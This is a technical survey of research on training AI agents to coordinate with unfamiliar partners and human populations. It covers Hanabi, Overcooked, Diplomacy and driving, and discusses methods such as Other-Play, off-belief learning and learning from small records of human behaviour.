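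*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) compares how well Hanabi agents score with other programs and how people rate them as teammates. Every pairing in a pool of hand-written and trained programs played 125 games. Among the agents that later played with people, one trained with Other-Play scored highest with the pool, at 16.4 points, followed by one trained with a related method called Any-Play, at 16.1. Three off-belief agents scored only 12.5 to 14.8. People nevertheless rated the off-belief agents among the best teammates and rated the Other-Play and Any-Play agents poorly. Testing an agent with the programs it will join is the right test, but a ranking from an arbitrary pool of programs can be misleading if the agent will join people.

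### Human proxies, and what cloning loses

The AH2AC2 proxies began as behavioural clones, which are networks trained on recorded games to predict a player's next move from everything that player could see at the time. Dizdarević and colleagues trained them on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, all played by people who use the community's conventions.

Pure clones are brittle. A few unusual moves lead to positions that the recorded players never reached, where the clone has nothing to copy. The two-player clones lost 11 and 18 per cent of their games with themselves, and the three-player clones lost 66 and 76 per cent. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore continued the training with self-play, but penalised the policy for moving away from the clone. The quantity that training minimises is

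(1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × distance from the clone,

where the self-play loss falls as the score rises, and the distance compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. A λ of 1 would keep the clone as it is, while a λ of 0 would let self-play wander off to conventions of its own. The resulting proxies lost fewer than 0.4 per cent of their games.

To check that the proxies still played like people, the team had them predict moves in games held back from training. The two-player proxies predicted 63 per cent of human moves, compared with 66 and 71 per cent for the clones, so they were more skilled than the clones but played somewhat less like people. They gave hints on 45 and 48 per cent of the turns when a hint was possible, close to the human rate of 47 per cent. The team did not have people play with the proxies, and describes that as the ultimate test, still to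 be done.

A clone can resemble the players it was trained on overall and still lose some of their conventions. Fukushima and Puphal trained one clone on 1,700 human games from the sample that AH2AC2 released, and a control clone on the same amount of play by the level 5 off-belief agent. The clones lost nearly every game with copies of themselves, so they had each clone play with the level 5 agent instead. They calculated each clone's convention gap, which is negative when plays fail more often than a literal reading of the hints predicts.

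| Card played | People's gap | Clone's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Right after a colour hint about a different card | +61.3 | −5.7 |
| Right after a rank hint about a different card | +41.1 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, which no hint has touched | +48.8 | −32.0 |

The clone learned the common convention that a colour hint means "play this card". When it played its newest card right after such a hint, its gap was +59.9 points, slightly above level 5's +56.8. But it lost the benefit of the rarer plays, including the finesse. It still played untouched cards, but at the wrong moments, and 95.5 per cent of its plays of untouched newest cards failed.

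The size of the loss is uncertain because the partner in these games, Level 5, hardly uses the finesse. Even a perfect imitation of a human player would be responding to signals that Level 5 never intended. With the same partner, the control clone had a gap of +2.6 on untouched newest cards, and Fukushima and Puphal conclude that the partner cannot explain all of the human clone's −32.0. But the control clone had learned from an agent without the human habit, so its result cannot show how a skilled human player would have fared.

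Scarce examples are a plausible cause, because each of these situations makes up only about 1 per cent of the plays in the human sample. More data helped the clones of level 5, raising the correlation between the clone's pattern of gaps and the original's from 0.84 with 1,858 games to 0.97 with 20,000. The AH2AC2 proxies learned from nearly 150,000 games and had further training, so they may have kept more of the rare conventions, but Fukushima and Puphal did not measure these proxies. If a proxy has lost the finesse, the test will not lower the score of a newcomer that also lacks it, and the problem will first appear when the newcomer plays with people.

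The source of the games also matters. The released two-player sample contains no lost games and no score below 13. A clone trained on it therefore has few examples of how people behave when a partner keeps misunderstanding them, as a badly matched newcomer does.

Results from different proxies, or from different versions of an agent, are not interchangeable. Dizdarević and colleagues report that a level 4 off-belief agent scored 21.04 with proxies that averaged 22.76 among themselves, a loss of 8 per cent. Chirra and colleagues' figures for the same kind of agent give a loss of 17 per cent. They averaged over four trained copies of the agent, which may account for some of the difference, but the proxies' own score also differs between the two studies. With the Will-Hanabi bot the loss is 75 per cent, even though the bot and the proxies both derive their conventions from the same community.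 This is possibly because the proxies use the whole history of a game and can respond to a partner's odd moves, while a bot with fixed rules may play as if its partner followed them too.

### When people's opinion and the score disagree

Only human partners can say what an agent is like to work with. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu and colleagues (2021) had participants play one series of games with a learned agent, built to play with strangers, and another with a hand-written program, without telling them which was which. The teams' scores did not differ statistically, but participants generally viewed the learned agent negatively. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, they found it unpredictable and untrustworthy even when the team scored well.

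Siu and colleagues ran a larger follow-up experiment in 2025, with 241 participants and eight agents. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, then rated, among other things, how well they understood the agent's intentions and whether they trusted it. Although participants earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score, the correlation between the score and the teamwork rating was only 0.20 once the researchers left out an agent that moved at random. The score therefore accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. An agent's results with the mixed pool of programs had no significant correlation with its rating. Among the learned agents, the correlation between inter-seed cross-play and the rating was 0.23.

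People rated the off-belief agents well, so they do not object to learned partners as such, but they did object to moves that looked like obvious mistakes. Participants could press a button whenever a partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43 per cent of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, that card was already known to be unplayable. Agents that more often discarded cards known to be playable also tended to receive lower ratings, although that comparison covers only seven agents, excluding the random one.

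The button is well suited to finding mismatches because it can catch breaches of conventions that people would not think to list. A record of the presses shows which turns to examine. Some flagged moves will be plain errors. Others may make sense under the agent's own conventions, or prove useful later, and still make the partner lose trust in the agent.

The participants in 2025 came mostly from a subject pool at MIT, and the researchers did not record their cultural background, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether a different host population would object to the same moves. The participants also did not play with another person, so there is no score or rating for hosts playing together to compare with the agents' results. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which developed questionnaires on how cooperative people find an AI partner, included that comparison.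 In one of its three studies, 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a hand-written agent and two with a learned one.

### What a test report should contain

A reader of the report should be able to recalculate the mismatch loss and judge to whom it applies. That takes at least the following:

- a description of the hosts, including where and when the testers recruited them or collected their records, and which records they left out;
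- the hosts' score among themselves, the newcomer's score with a copy of itself, and the score of the two together in each seat or role;
- the rule for scoring failed attempts, the share of attempts that failed, and the median alongside the average;
- the number of separate training runs and of games per pair, with a margin of error that allows for runs appearing in several pairs;
- separate results for artificial partners, human proxies and people, since an average over all three describes nobody;
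- the situations in which the pair went wrong, because a lower total does not identify the convention responsible;
- the hosts' ratings of the newcomer and of a human partner, and the moves they questioned.

The number of games is worth planning, because scores with unfamiliar partners vary widely. In Siu and colleagues' pool, the level 4 off-belief agent's scores had a standard deviation of about 8 points. With that much variation, an average over 1,000 games has a standard error of about 0.26 points, compared with about 1.6 for 25 games. Programs can easily play 1,000 games, but people rarely will, so a test with people can detect only large differences unless many take part.

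The testers should also settle the plan before they see any results. AH2AC2 keeps its proxies on a server, requires teams to register, and allows each registered agent a single run of 1,000 games. Without such a limit, a team could keep adjusting its agent until it suited those proxies, and the test would no longer show how the agent handles unfamiliar hosts.

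## Training with a small record of local behaviour

When tests show a large mismatch loss, the most direct remedy would be to train the agent inside the host population. But reinforcement learning can take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and people will rarely take part in that many. Recording what the hosts already do is much easier. In 2019, Lerer and Peysakhovich used a method they called observationally augmented self-play (OSP) to show that a record far too small to teach an agent its task can still guide it to the hosts' convention.

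### How a few observations steer self-play

The record is a list of pairs, each consisting of a situation *s* and the action *a* that a member of the host population took in it. Simulated agents then practise together as in ordinary self-play, but each one adjusts its policy π to maximise

average reward + λ × Σ log π(*a* | *s*),

where the sum runs over the recorded pairs for that agent's position in the group. The logarithm is zero when the policy is certain to take the recorded action and falls without limit as the probability of that action approaches zero. The weight λ sets how much the record counts, and with λ at zero this is plain self-play.

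A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning ends in that convention. In the corridor, the basin for keeping right is every starting point above 50 per cent.

Training now also includes one observation of a local person keeping right, with λ = 0.1. If both copies keep right with probability *q*, the reward changes *q* at a rate of 4*q* − 2, and the observation adds 0.1/*q* to that rate. The total is positive for every *q* above 0.444, so the basin for keeping right now starts at about 44 per cent, and a run that begins at 49 per cent ends on the right. With λ = 1 the total is always positive, so every run ends on the right.

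The smaller weight also causes runs that start out keeping right less than 44 per cent of the time to settle at about 6 per cent, which is not an equilibrium of the original game. Lerer and Peysakhovich give a starker example, in which five agents choose A or B and each earns a point for every other agent that made the same choice. Forcing one agent to choose A makes a new stable outcome possible, in which the other four choose B. Shrinking λ to zero during training avoids the problem, although a fixed λ of 1 caused no visible problems in their experiments.

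They also proved a theorem about a simpler learning process, in which two players take turns switching to the best response to each other's current policy. The observations change only the initial policy, by replacing its action in each recorded situation with the recorded one. The theorem assumes that this process always converges, and that when one player moves closer to a convention, the other's best response never moves further from it. Observations of the hosts then never shrink the basin of the hosts' convention, and there is always at least one situation in which an observation enlarges it. The theorem doesn't identify that situation, and it doesn't cover neural networks trained on the combined objective, for which the evidence is experimental.

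### Traffic, language and a stag hunt

In the traffic experiment, ten drivers moved around a grid, each seeing only its immediate surroundings. A driver gained 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 5 for hitting another driver. Twenty runs of plain self-play produced both left-driving and right-driving societies. Lerer and Peysakhovich then trained new drivers with OSP and put each one among nine drivers from one of these societies. Twenty observations, two for each of the society's ten drivers, were enough for the newcomer to learn the correct side and score nearly as well as a driver trained with that society from the start. Behavioural cloning on the same observations produced poor drivers.

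The language experiment used the game with 20 symbols and three landmarks. Copying alone produced good speakers, which only have to learn one symbol for each landmark, but it failed badly for listeners, which also have to travel to the landmark from wherever they start. Listeners trained by copying fewer than 1,024 observations scored too low to appear on the published chart. OSP produced good listeners from a relatively small record.

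The third game was a stag hunt on an 8-by-8 grid. Stepping on a plant earned an agent 1 point, while stepping on the stag earned both agents 5 points if they did it at the same moment and nothing otherwise. Early in training, agents rarely reached the stag together, so plants earned them more points, and agents trained by plain self-play never learned to hunt. To create a host that hunted, the researchers temporarily changed the rewards. Newcomers trained under the original rewards with a moderate number of observations of the hunters often learned to hunt too. They outscored pairs that had trained together without observations, because those pairs had learned to go for plants instead.

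Copying fails in these games for the same reason as in Hanabi, where the clones had no examples to follow in unfamiliar positions. Seeing a driver twice may reveal the correct side of the road, but it doesn't show an agent how to reach every destination without a crash. The agent learns that by practising in self-play.

The assumption that the hosts are in equilibrium makes each observation more informative. Suppose the speaker's code gives each landmark its own symbol. Seeing the symbol for one landmark cuts the 6,840 possible codes to 342, a second symbol cuts them to 18, and a third leaves one. The traffic game had only two possible kinds of society. In a small game, one could list all the equilibria and pick the one that best fits the record. OSP is a practical substitute for games where the list would be too long.

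### Human partners, unpaired examples and Diplomacy

Research over the next three years loosened parts of this method. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) dropped the equilibrium assumption because people often play imperfectly. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five Overcooked kitchens, then trained one clone of the human players on half of the records and a second clone on the other half. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to score as high as possible with the first clone as its partner, and tested the agent with the second.

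The team also tested the agents with 60 people, each of whom played with one type of agent. The agent trained with the clone outscored the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and roughly equalled the better of them in the other two. In some kitchens it also outscored pairs of people. It did worst where the clone was a poor model of human play. Carroll and colleagues think it unlikely that the clone helped simply because its erratic moves exposed the agent to more situations, because training among a varied group of agents should also have exposed the agent to more situations, and it didn't help.

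An agent can work well with people without behaving like them. Dizdarević and colleagues trained Hanabi agents on the 1,858 two-player games they released and tested the agents with the team's human proxies. In the table, a lower prediction error means the agent's choices are closer to those of human players.

| Use of the record | Average score with proxies | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 2.12 | 0.86 |
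| Self-play held close to the clone | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Agent trained with the clone as partner | 19.41 | 10.82 |

The agent that imitated humans best was the worst partner, while the least accurate imitator was the best. Even so, an off-belief agent that used no human games scored 21.04. An agent trained with a clone of the full record of over 100,000 games reached 22.59, so the small record accounted for part of the shortfall. The order also changed in three-player games, where self-play held close to the clone scored 14.03 and the agent trained with the clone scored 11.89, so no one way of using a small record was best in both settings.

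OSP needs records that pair each host's action with the situation the host was in. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) added unpaired examples, which are actions recorded without their situations. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the hosts' actions from the agent's. The agent's training objective combines self-play, a few paired examples and a reward for actions that the discriminator classifies as the hosts'.

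An agent that has to choose right or left in each of six situations has 2⁶ = 64 possible policies. Knowing only that the hosts go right in three situations and left in three leaves 20. If they go right in five, six policies remain, and if they always go right, only one does. Unpaired examples therefore help most when the hosts favour a few actions. They don't show which action belongs to which situation, and in a task where one agent guided another to a target, they brought no clear benefit until there were at least two paired examples. In each of three tasks, the method at some point did as well as rivals that had twice as many paired examples. All the partners in these tests were programs.

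The strategy board game Diplomacy provided a harder test. In the "no-press" version, seven players compete for territory without talking and submit their orders simultaneously. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly, so even rivals depend on shared expectations. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. It soundly beat top human players in a two-player version. In the full game, equally good players would average 14.3 per cent of the points. A single DORA scored 11.0 per cent among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games, while a single SearchBot scored 1.1 per cent among six DORAs. When a single DORA played among six from a separate training run, it scored 3.2 or 7.5 per cent, depending on which run it came from.

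Agents that started self-play from a clone still drifted away from human play as training continued. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) penalised their agent, Diplodocus, throughout training for moving away from the clone. Diplodocus planned for a population in which some players stayed close to the clone and others pursued points more freely, and it mostly pursued points itself.

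The researchers ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, in which each game had one agent and six human players. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27 and 26 per cent, ranking first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13 per cent and ranked 32nd. An agent trained only to do well against the clone averaged 23 per cent and ranked sixth. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than that agent or the best people, but its lead over DORA was large.

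### Half an hour of driving

None of this work established how small the record could be. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured this for simulated driving in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained a policy to imitate a small amount of recorded driving and applied the same kind of penalty during self-play. This penalty applies in every situation the policy reaches, whereas OSP compares the agent with the hosts only in recorded situations. The reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Self-play supplied the equivalent of about 63 years of driving.

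The test put one simulated car among road users that repeated their recorded movements. The table gives the share of test scenes in which the car caused a collision. The imitation method uses a larger model that learns mainly by copying.

| Recorded driving used | Self-play with clone penalty | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain self-play) | 2.1% | – |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 25.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 12.5% |
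| 3 hours | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| 52 days | – | 1.6% |

Nearly all the benefit came from the first half hour. Collisions were also less severe. Of those the car caused, 2.0 per cent involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3 per cent under plain self-play.

Some of the improvement may come from slower driving rather than from learned conventions. Cars trained with the penalty took an average of 64 time steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for plain self-play. With the half-hour record, they also left the road slightly more often, in 1.4 per cent of scenes rather than 0.6 per cent. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the rate of collisions they caused rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent. The half hour counts only the driving that the clone copied. The maps, starting positions and destinations used in self-play also came from recorded traffic,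 so a team entering a new city would need more than 30 minutes of video.

Another recent approach uses the record to extract principles instead of training a clone. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,456 encounters between 96 people who controlled either a pedestrian or a car at a crossing. The first to cross earned a bonus, players lost points for changing speed, and both lost heavily in a collision. The team compared good encounters with bad ones and found that in the good ones the outcome became predictable early, one side yielded while the other went ahead, and the side with the better position usually went first.

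The team turned these patterns into numerical measures and used them to guide language models, then trained small, fast policies from the results. Playing live with people, these policies scored nearly four times as much as a baseline strategy and 43 per cent more than pairs of people. The patterns probably apply to many populations, because they describe how two parties avoid a deadlock. But they may not reveal a purely local convention, such as which side to pass on, because either side is equally predictable once everyone keeps to it.

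### When the hosts don't share one convention

OSP assumes the hosts have settled on one convention, but Carroll and colleagues found that people in a ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen had no fixed preference for going clockwise or counterclockwise. The self-play agents usually stuck to one direction for each part of the task, and kept bumping into people until the person gave way. The agent trained with a clone was more flexible. It kept to the shorter route when fetching soup, but often adapted to the person's route when carrying onions.

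A mixed population also makes a small record less reliable. In the French corridor, where 81 per cent of passes were on the right, fewer than one in 2,000 random samples of 20 passes would have a majority on the left. In the Tokyo museum, where about 62 per cent of passes were on the left, about 9 per cent of such samples would have a majority on the right and about 10 per cent would be tied. Twenty observations were enough in the traffic game because every driver in a society followed the same rule.

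Even a perfect estimate of the average can lead to the wrong policy. A clone trained on pooled museum records would treat each visitor as having a 0.62 probability of going left. The best response is always to keep left, which earns +0.24 on average. But suppose that 62 per cent of visitors always kept left and the rest always kept right. An agent that recognised returning visitors could then match each of them and earn +1 on average. To reveal this, the record has to show which actions came from the same person, though an anonymous number for each person would be enough. The agent would have to work out strangers' habits after it arrives.

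The player types that Diplodocus used in planning only partly solve this problem, because they differ in how closely they follow one clone but not in which convention they follow. Carroll and colleagues suggested training several clones on different people and using the one that best fits the current partner.

Several copies of an agent may also join a group at once. Tucker and colleagues average the score over every possible mix, so for a group of three they test one newcomer with two hosts and two newcomers with one host. That average can hide the fact that an agent does well alongside its own copies but badly as the only newcomer. The Diplomacy tests avoid this problem because they place one agent among six others.

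### Records that leave people out

A small record must represent the hosts' behaviour well, but ordinary data cleaning can make it less representative. Carroll and colleagues removed games that were too short or had very low scores. Fukushima and Puphal used only completed Hanabi games and excluded suspected bots. Excluding bots makes sense in a study of people, but removing failed or abandoned games creates the same gap found in the released Hanabi sample, which has no lost games. Yang and colleagues instead kept collisions in their data and learned from how they differed from the other examples.

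The number of people matters as well as the number of actions. Fukushima and Puphal's 425 games came from only 95 pairs of players, so they treated each pair as a unit when calculating margins of error. In the driving study, the clone learned only from the self-driving car in each scene, because that car's recorded path was usually the most accurate. If the car drives differently from the people around it, the clone will pick up the car's habits. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that their small record may have been enough partly because driving in the dataset is uniform.

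Unpaired examples are risky because the discriminator rewards an agent for reproducing whatever mix of actions the record contains. Tucker and colleagues note that a record with a single action would push the agent to use only that action, even where it works badly. They noticed the problem in early trials, when agents fooled the discriminator but did worse in self-play, and fixed it with more examples and a smaller weight. They also warn that someone could use a trained discriminator to single out people who don't behave like the majority.

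### Hosts who react to the newcomer

A recording can't respond to the agent. In the driving tests, replayed cars sometimes hit the agent's car from behind because they could not brake for it, so the researchers separately counted the collisions the agent caused. Training against recordings can also leave an agent less prepared for cars that do respond. Cars trained directly against replayed traffic caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes with that traffic, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when copies of the same policy drove together.

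A clone responds to its partner, but the Overcooked clones, unlike people, didn't learn during a game. In a cramped kitchen, self-play agents kept taking one route to the serving counter even when someone was in the way, and people learned to stay clear of it. People made up for some of this rigidity, which raised the self-play agents' scores and probably explains why the advantage of training with a clone was smaller with real people than in simulation.

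## Training without local data

Sometimes developers cannot get even half an hour of recordings. A manufacturer may ship the same delivery robot to hundreds of buildings, and an agent on a games website may meet a different stranger every time. A developer who knows nothing about the hosts can still train the agent to avoid conventions that a stranger could not guess, or train it with partners that follow many different conventions so that it learns to recognise the one it meets.

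### Choices that survive relabelling

Other-Play, the method behind some of the Hanabi agents described earlier, avoids conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. Hu and colleagues explain it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1.0 and the tenth is worth 0.9. The players share no names or positions for the nine, so nothing distinguishes one from another. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1.0 in training. A separately trained partner will have settled on the same lever only one time in nine, so the average score with that partner is 0.11. Two strangers who both pull the 0.9 lever match every time, but agents trained together would never choose it because they can score 1.0 with another lever.

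A symmetry of a game is a way of relabelling its situations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1.0 levers. Other-Play searches for the policy π that maximises

average of *J*(π, φ(π)) over all symmetries φ,

where φ(π) is the same policy after relabelling. If π pulls a 1.0 lever, relabelling moves the partner's choice to each of the nine equally often, and the average is 1/9. If π pulls the 0.9 lever, every relabelling leaves the choice where it was, and the average is 0.9. In practice, each agent trains on its own randomly relabelled copy of the game. Hu and colleagues shuffled the five colours in Hanabi, so that one agent's red might be its partner's blue. A code in which red means "discard" and blue means "play" then fails during training.

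*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* proves that if every developer has to work without shared labels, no training method beats having everyone use Other-Play. People do share labels, though. Many people choosing from a row of ten levers would probably try the one at the end, a conspicuous choice that game theorists call a focal point. An Other-Play agent ignores such cues by design, even in populations that rely on them.

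Other-Play still helped in a small Hanabi test with people. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. It averaged 15.75 points, while the self-play agent averaged only 9.15, despite having averaged 20.99 with agents from other runs of its own training method.

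Other-Play removes only the conventions that break a symmetry the developer has listed. One agent trained with shuffled colours used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works whatever the colours are called. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) shows that Other-Play can also have several incompatible solutions, as in a lever game with two stages. After two players pull the same one of two levers, they must choose again. They can both stay or both switch, and either plan works however the levers are labelled, but if one stays and the other switches, they choose different levers. The paper therefore adds a tie-breaking rule.

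### Taking past actions literally

Off-belief learning suppresses codes that, like the fifth-card code, give a hint a meaning beyond what it states, and it does so without a list of symmetries. In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Hu, Lerer and colleagues train an agent to interpret its partner's past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, and to assume that everyone will follow the agent's own new policy, π₁, from now on. At level 1, π₀ picks actions at random. A random player is just as likely to point out a green card when it is unplayable as when it is playable, so the agent learns from the hint only that the card is green.

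In this scheme, the value of a position is the reward that π₁ would earn from there on, averaged over the hidden situations that π₀ would make likely. For Hanabi, a second network estimates which cards the agent could be holding if π₀ had played the game so far. The training program deals the agent one of these possible hands, simulates the partner's reply and updates the policy from the result.

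A small game shows why the method treats past and future differently. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet too, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob then guesses, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or opts out and gains 0.5. Self-play pairs use the light as a code and earn 10, but half of the mixed pairs have opposite codes and lose 10.

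An off-belief Bob learns nothing from the light, so a guess would earn him 0 on average and he opts out. Alice can therefore expect 0.5 points from using the light, 1 from ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes it in every run. If she expected Bob's future moves to be random as well, she would end the game for 1 point, because showing him the pet would not be worth the 5 points.

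Hu and colleagues proved that, for a given π₀ and a given setting for how sharply the policy favours better actions, the method has exactly one solution. Separate runs should therefore agree, apart from training errors. Level 2 uses the level 1 policy as its π₀, so it treats each hint as one its partner had a sensible reason to choose over others. Each further level adds another step of this reasoning. With a clone of human players, the average Hanabi score rose from 13.6 at level 1 to 16.8 at level 4, compared with 8.6 for Other-Play. Level 6, however, did worse than level 4 with the human proxies in the later tests.

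Even level 1 agents convey slightly more than the literal content of their hints because, as Fukushima and colleagues point out, they assume their partner acts at random but don't act at random themselves.

The proof that off-belief learning has a single solution requires players to take turns. In a one-step game where both move at once, there are no past actions to interpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play. In the corridor, it could settle on either side. A developer can make the solution unique by treating one walker as choosing first, without letting the second see that choice. But the second walker then expects the first to choose at random and has no reason to favour either side, so the two block each other half the time.

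### Rewarding varied choices

Ordinary self-play can also produce compatible agents if its reward includes a large enough bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. A weight α sets the size of the bonus. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained the "high-entropy" Hanabi agents this way in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*.

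In the smallest example, two players each choose A, B or C. They earn 2 if both choose A or both choose B, lose 2 if one chooses A and the other B, and earn 1 if either chooses C. With a small bonus, some runs settle on A and others on B, so players from runs that settled differently lose 2 when paired. A large bonus keeps each player's choices of A and B nearly even, so the gains and losses from choosing either one roughly cancel out and C becomes the better option. In this game, separate runs stopped clashing once the bonus weight, α, passed a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2.

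A policy trained this way still makes many poor choices because the bonus rewards them. Forkel and colleagues therefore have the agent always take its most probable action after training. This recovers much of the lost skill, as long as the trained policy gives good actions the highest probability.

The researchers proved that every game has a finite threshold above which training always ends in the same policy, and that this policy respects all the game's symmetries. The proof applies to an idealised learner that follows the exact direction of improvement and stores a separate entry for every situation. An earlier version also covered noisy training steps, but the researchers found a mistake in that part and now present it only as a conjecture.

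The method is simple to use because it needs no list of symmetries or imagined hands. A two-player Hanabi run took about 40 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 240 for a level 6 off-belief agent. In Overcooked, agents from different runs could still become more compatible at a weight of 0.50, although earlier studies had used at most 0.1.

But a bonus large enough to remove clashes can also prevent useful cooperation. In a version of the pet game where removing the barrier deducts 3 points, the method finds the good solution, worth 7 points. If removing it deducts 8, showing Bob the pet would still earn 2 points overall, but the trained Alice ends the game for 1. The bonus makes Bob guess partly at random even when he can see the pet, so she can't count on him to earn back the deducted points. In the card game Yokai, agents from different training runs agreed only when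 the bonus was weighted so heavily that they could no longer learn to play effectively.

### When nothing in the task settles the choice

These methods succeed when the task has an option that does well without prior agreement, such as the 0.9 lever or the barrier. The corridor has no such option. If two copies of an agent each keep right with probability *q*, the reward changes *q* at a rate of 4*q* − 2, and an entropy bonus adds α ln((1 − *q*)/*q*). When α is at least 1, every run ends at *q* = 0.5. Agents from different runs then do as well together as copies of the same agent, but every pair blocks each other half the time.

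No cleverer training can do better if the hosts are equally likely to keep left or right and give no cue. An agent that keeps right with probability *q* matches a right-keeping host with probability *q* and a left-keeping host with probability 1 − *q*. Its average success is

½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½,

whatever *q* is, so no policy can match more than half of the possible hosts on first meeting. To improve on that, the developer has to change the situation. The robot could stop by the wall until people have passed, which costs time but works on either side, or it could pick up a cue during the encounter.

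### Agreeing during the encounter

People who need to make the same choice often watch where the other person looks. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar signal into trained agents. In its task, two players must pick the same card out of five. Each sees the cards in a different order and in different colours, so they can't coordinate by position or colour. They have seven steps to deliberate before each makes a private choice. Random picks match 20 per cent of the time.

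The MATE method adds two things to Other-Play. The first is a map that each agent receives at every step, showing which parts of the image its partner's network weighted most heavily at the previous step. The second is a training signal that draws each agent's attention to the objects its partner will attend to next. Self-play agents always matched with their training partner but matched only at chance with partners from other training runs. Other-Play agents matched at chance with both. MATE agents matched 87 per cent of the time with their training partner and 82 per cent with partners from other runs.

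The other agents could not see what their partner was attending to, so part of MATE's advantage comes from having a channel at all, but the channel alone is not enough. When the team kept the map but removed the training signal that ties attention to objects, the agents' performance fell back to chance. When they removed the relabelling, each pair developed a private code and again failed with strangers.

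The benefit was smaller in a harder kitchen game, where only one cook sees the recipe and the other must infer it from the ingredients being carried. MATE averaged 132 points across runs, compared with 117 for Other-Play and 125 for the high-entropy method. The high-entropy method's standard error was 14, so its comparison with MATE is inconclusive. The cooks' fields of view overlapped for only about 262 of 400 steps. All the partners were programs trained in the same way, and nobody has yet tested MATE with people. A person has no attention map to send, so a robot would have to track the person's gaze and make its own visible.

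### Practising with many partners

An agent can also pick up a cue from its partner's first actions, if it has learned what different first actions mean. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, train for this with a two-stage method they call fictitious co-play. In the first stage, 32 agents learn Overcooked by self-play from different random initializations. The program saves a copy of each agent before training, at half its final score, and at the end of training, which gives 96 partners. In the second stage, a new agent with a memory learns to score as high as possible with partners drawn from this pool. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent must do all the adapting.

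In a study with 114 people, this agent scored higher than agents trained through self-play, agents trained in a population that learned together, and agents trained with a clone, a model that imitates human players. People also preferred it as a partner. Carroll and colleagues had found no benefit from training in a varied group, but Strouse and colleagues argue that agents that learn together, as those did, come to play alike. The clone had learned from only half of the five human games recorded in each kitchen.

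Much of fictitious co-play's success comes from including half-trained and untrained partners in training. Without them, the number of soups delivered fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a human proxy and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. Adding partners with different types of network did not improve results. Weak partners teach an agent to cope with idle or clumsy behaviour, which is useful with human beginners but is a different skill from recognising a convention.

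Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) conclude in *OvercookedV2* that agents fail with strangers in the original Overcooked largely because they reach situations they have never practised. They consider the game unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination, so they designed a new version with hidden information and random events. Some of its kitchens require partners to work out a protocol during play. The table gives their baseline scores as reported by Chirra and colleagues, first with the training partner and then with partners from other runs. "Wider practice" is self-play that exposes the agents to many more situations.

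| Kitchen | Self-play | Wider practice | Other-Play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
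| Test-time, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |

In the simple Grounded Coordination kitchen, fictitious co-play scores best with strangers, at 46 points, and keeps most of its own score. But 46 is poor compared with the 154 points that self-play partners earn, and the standard deviation of 47 shows that results varied greatly between pairs. Practice with a wider range of partners triples self-play's score with strangers in the first kitchen but leaves it below zero in the last four, where an agent cannot learn what its partner means from more practice alone.

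Other-Play's weakness here may come partly from the images. Benintendi and colleagues raised its score with strangers in the first kitchen from 47 to 117 by centring each image on the agent. With the original images, agents had formed conventions around fixed positions, and swapping the ingredients did not remove those conventions.

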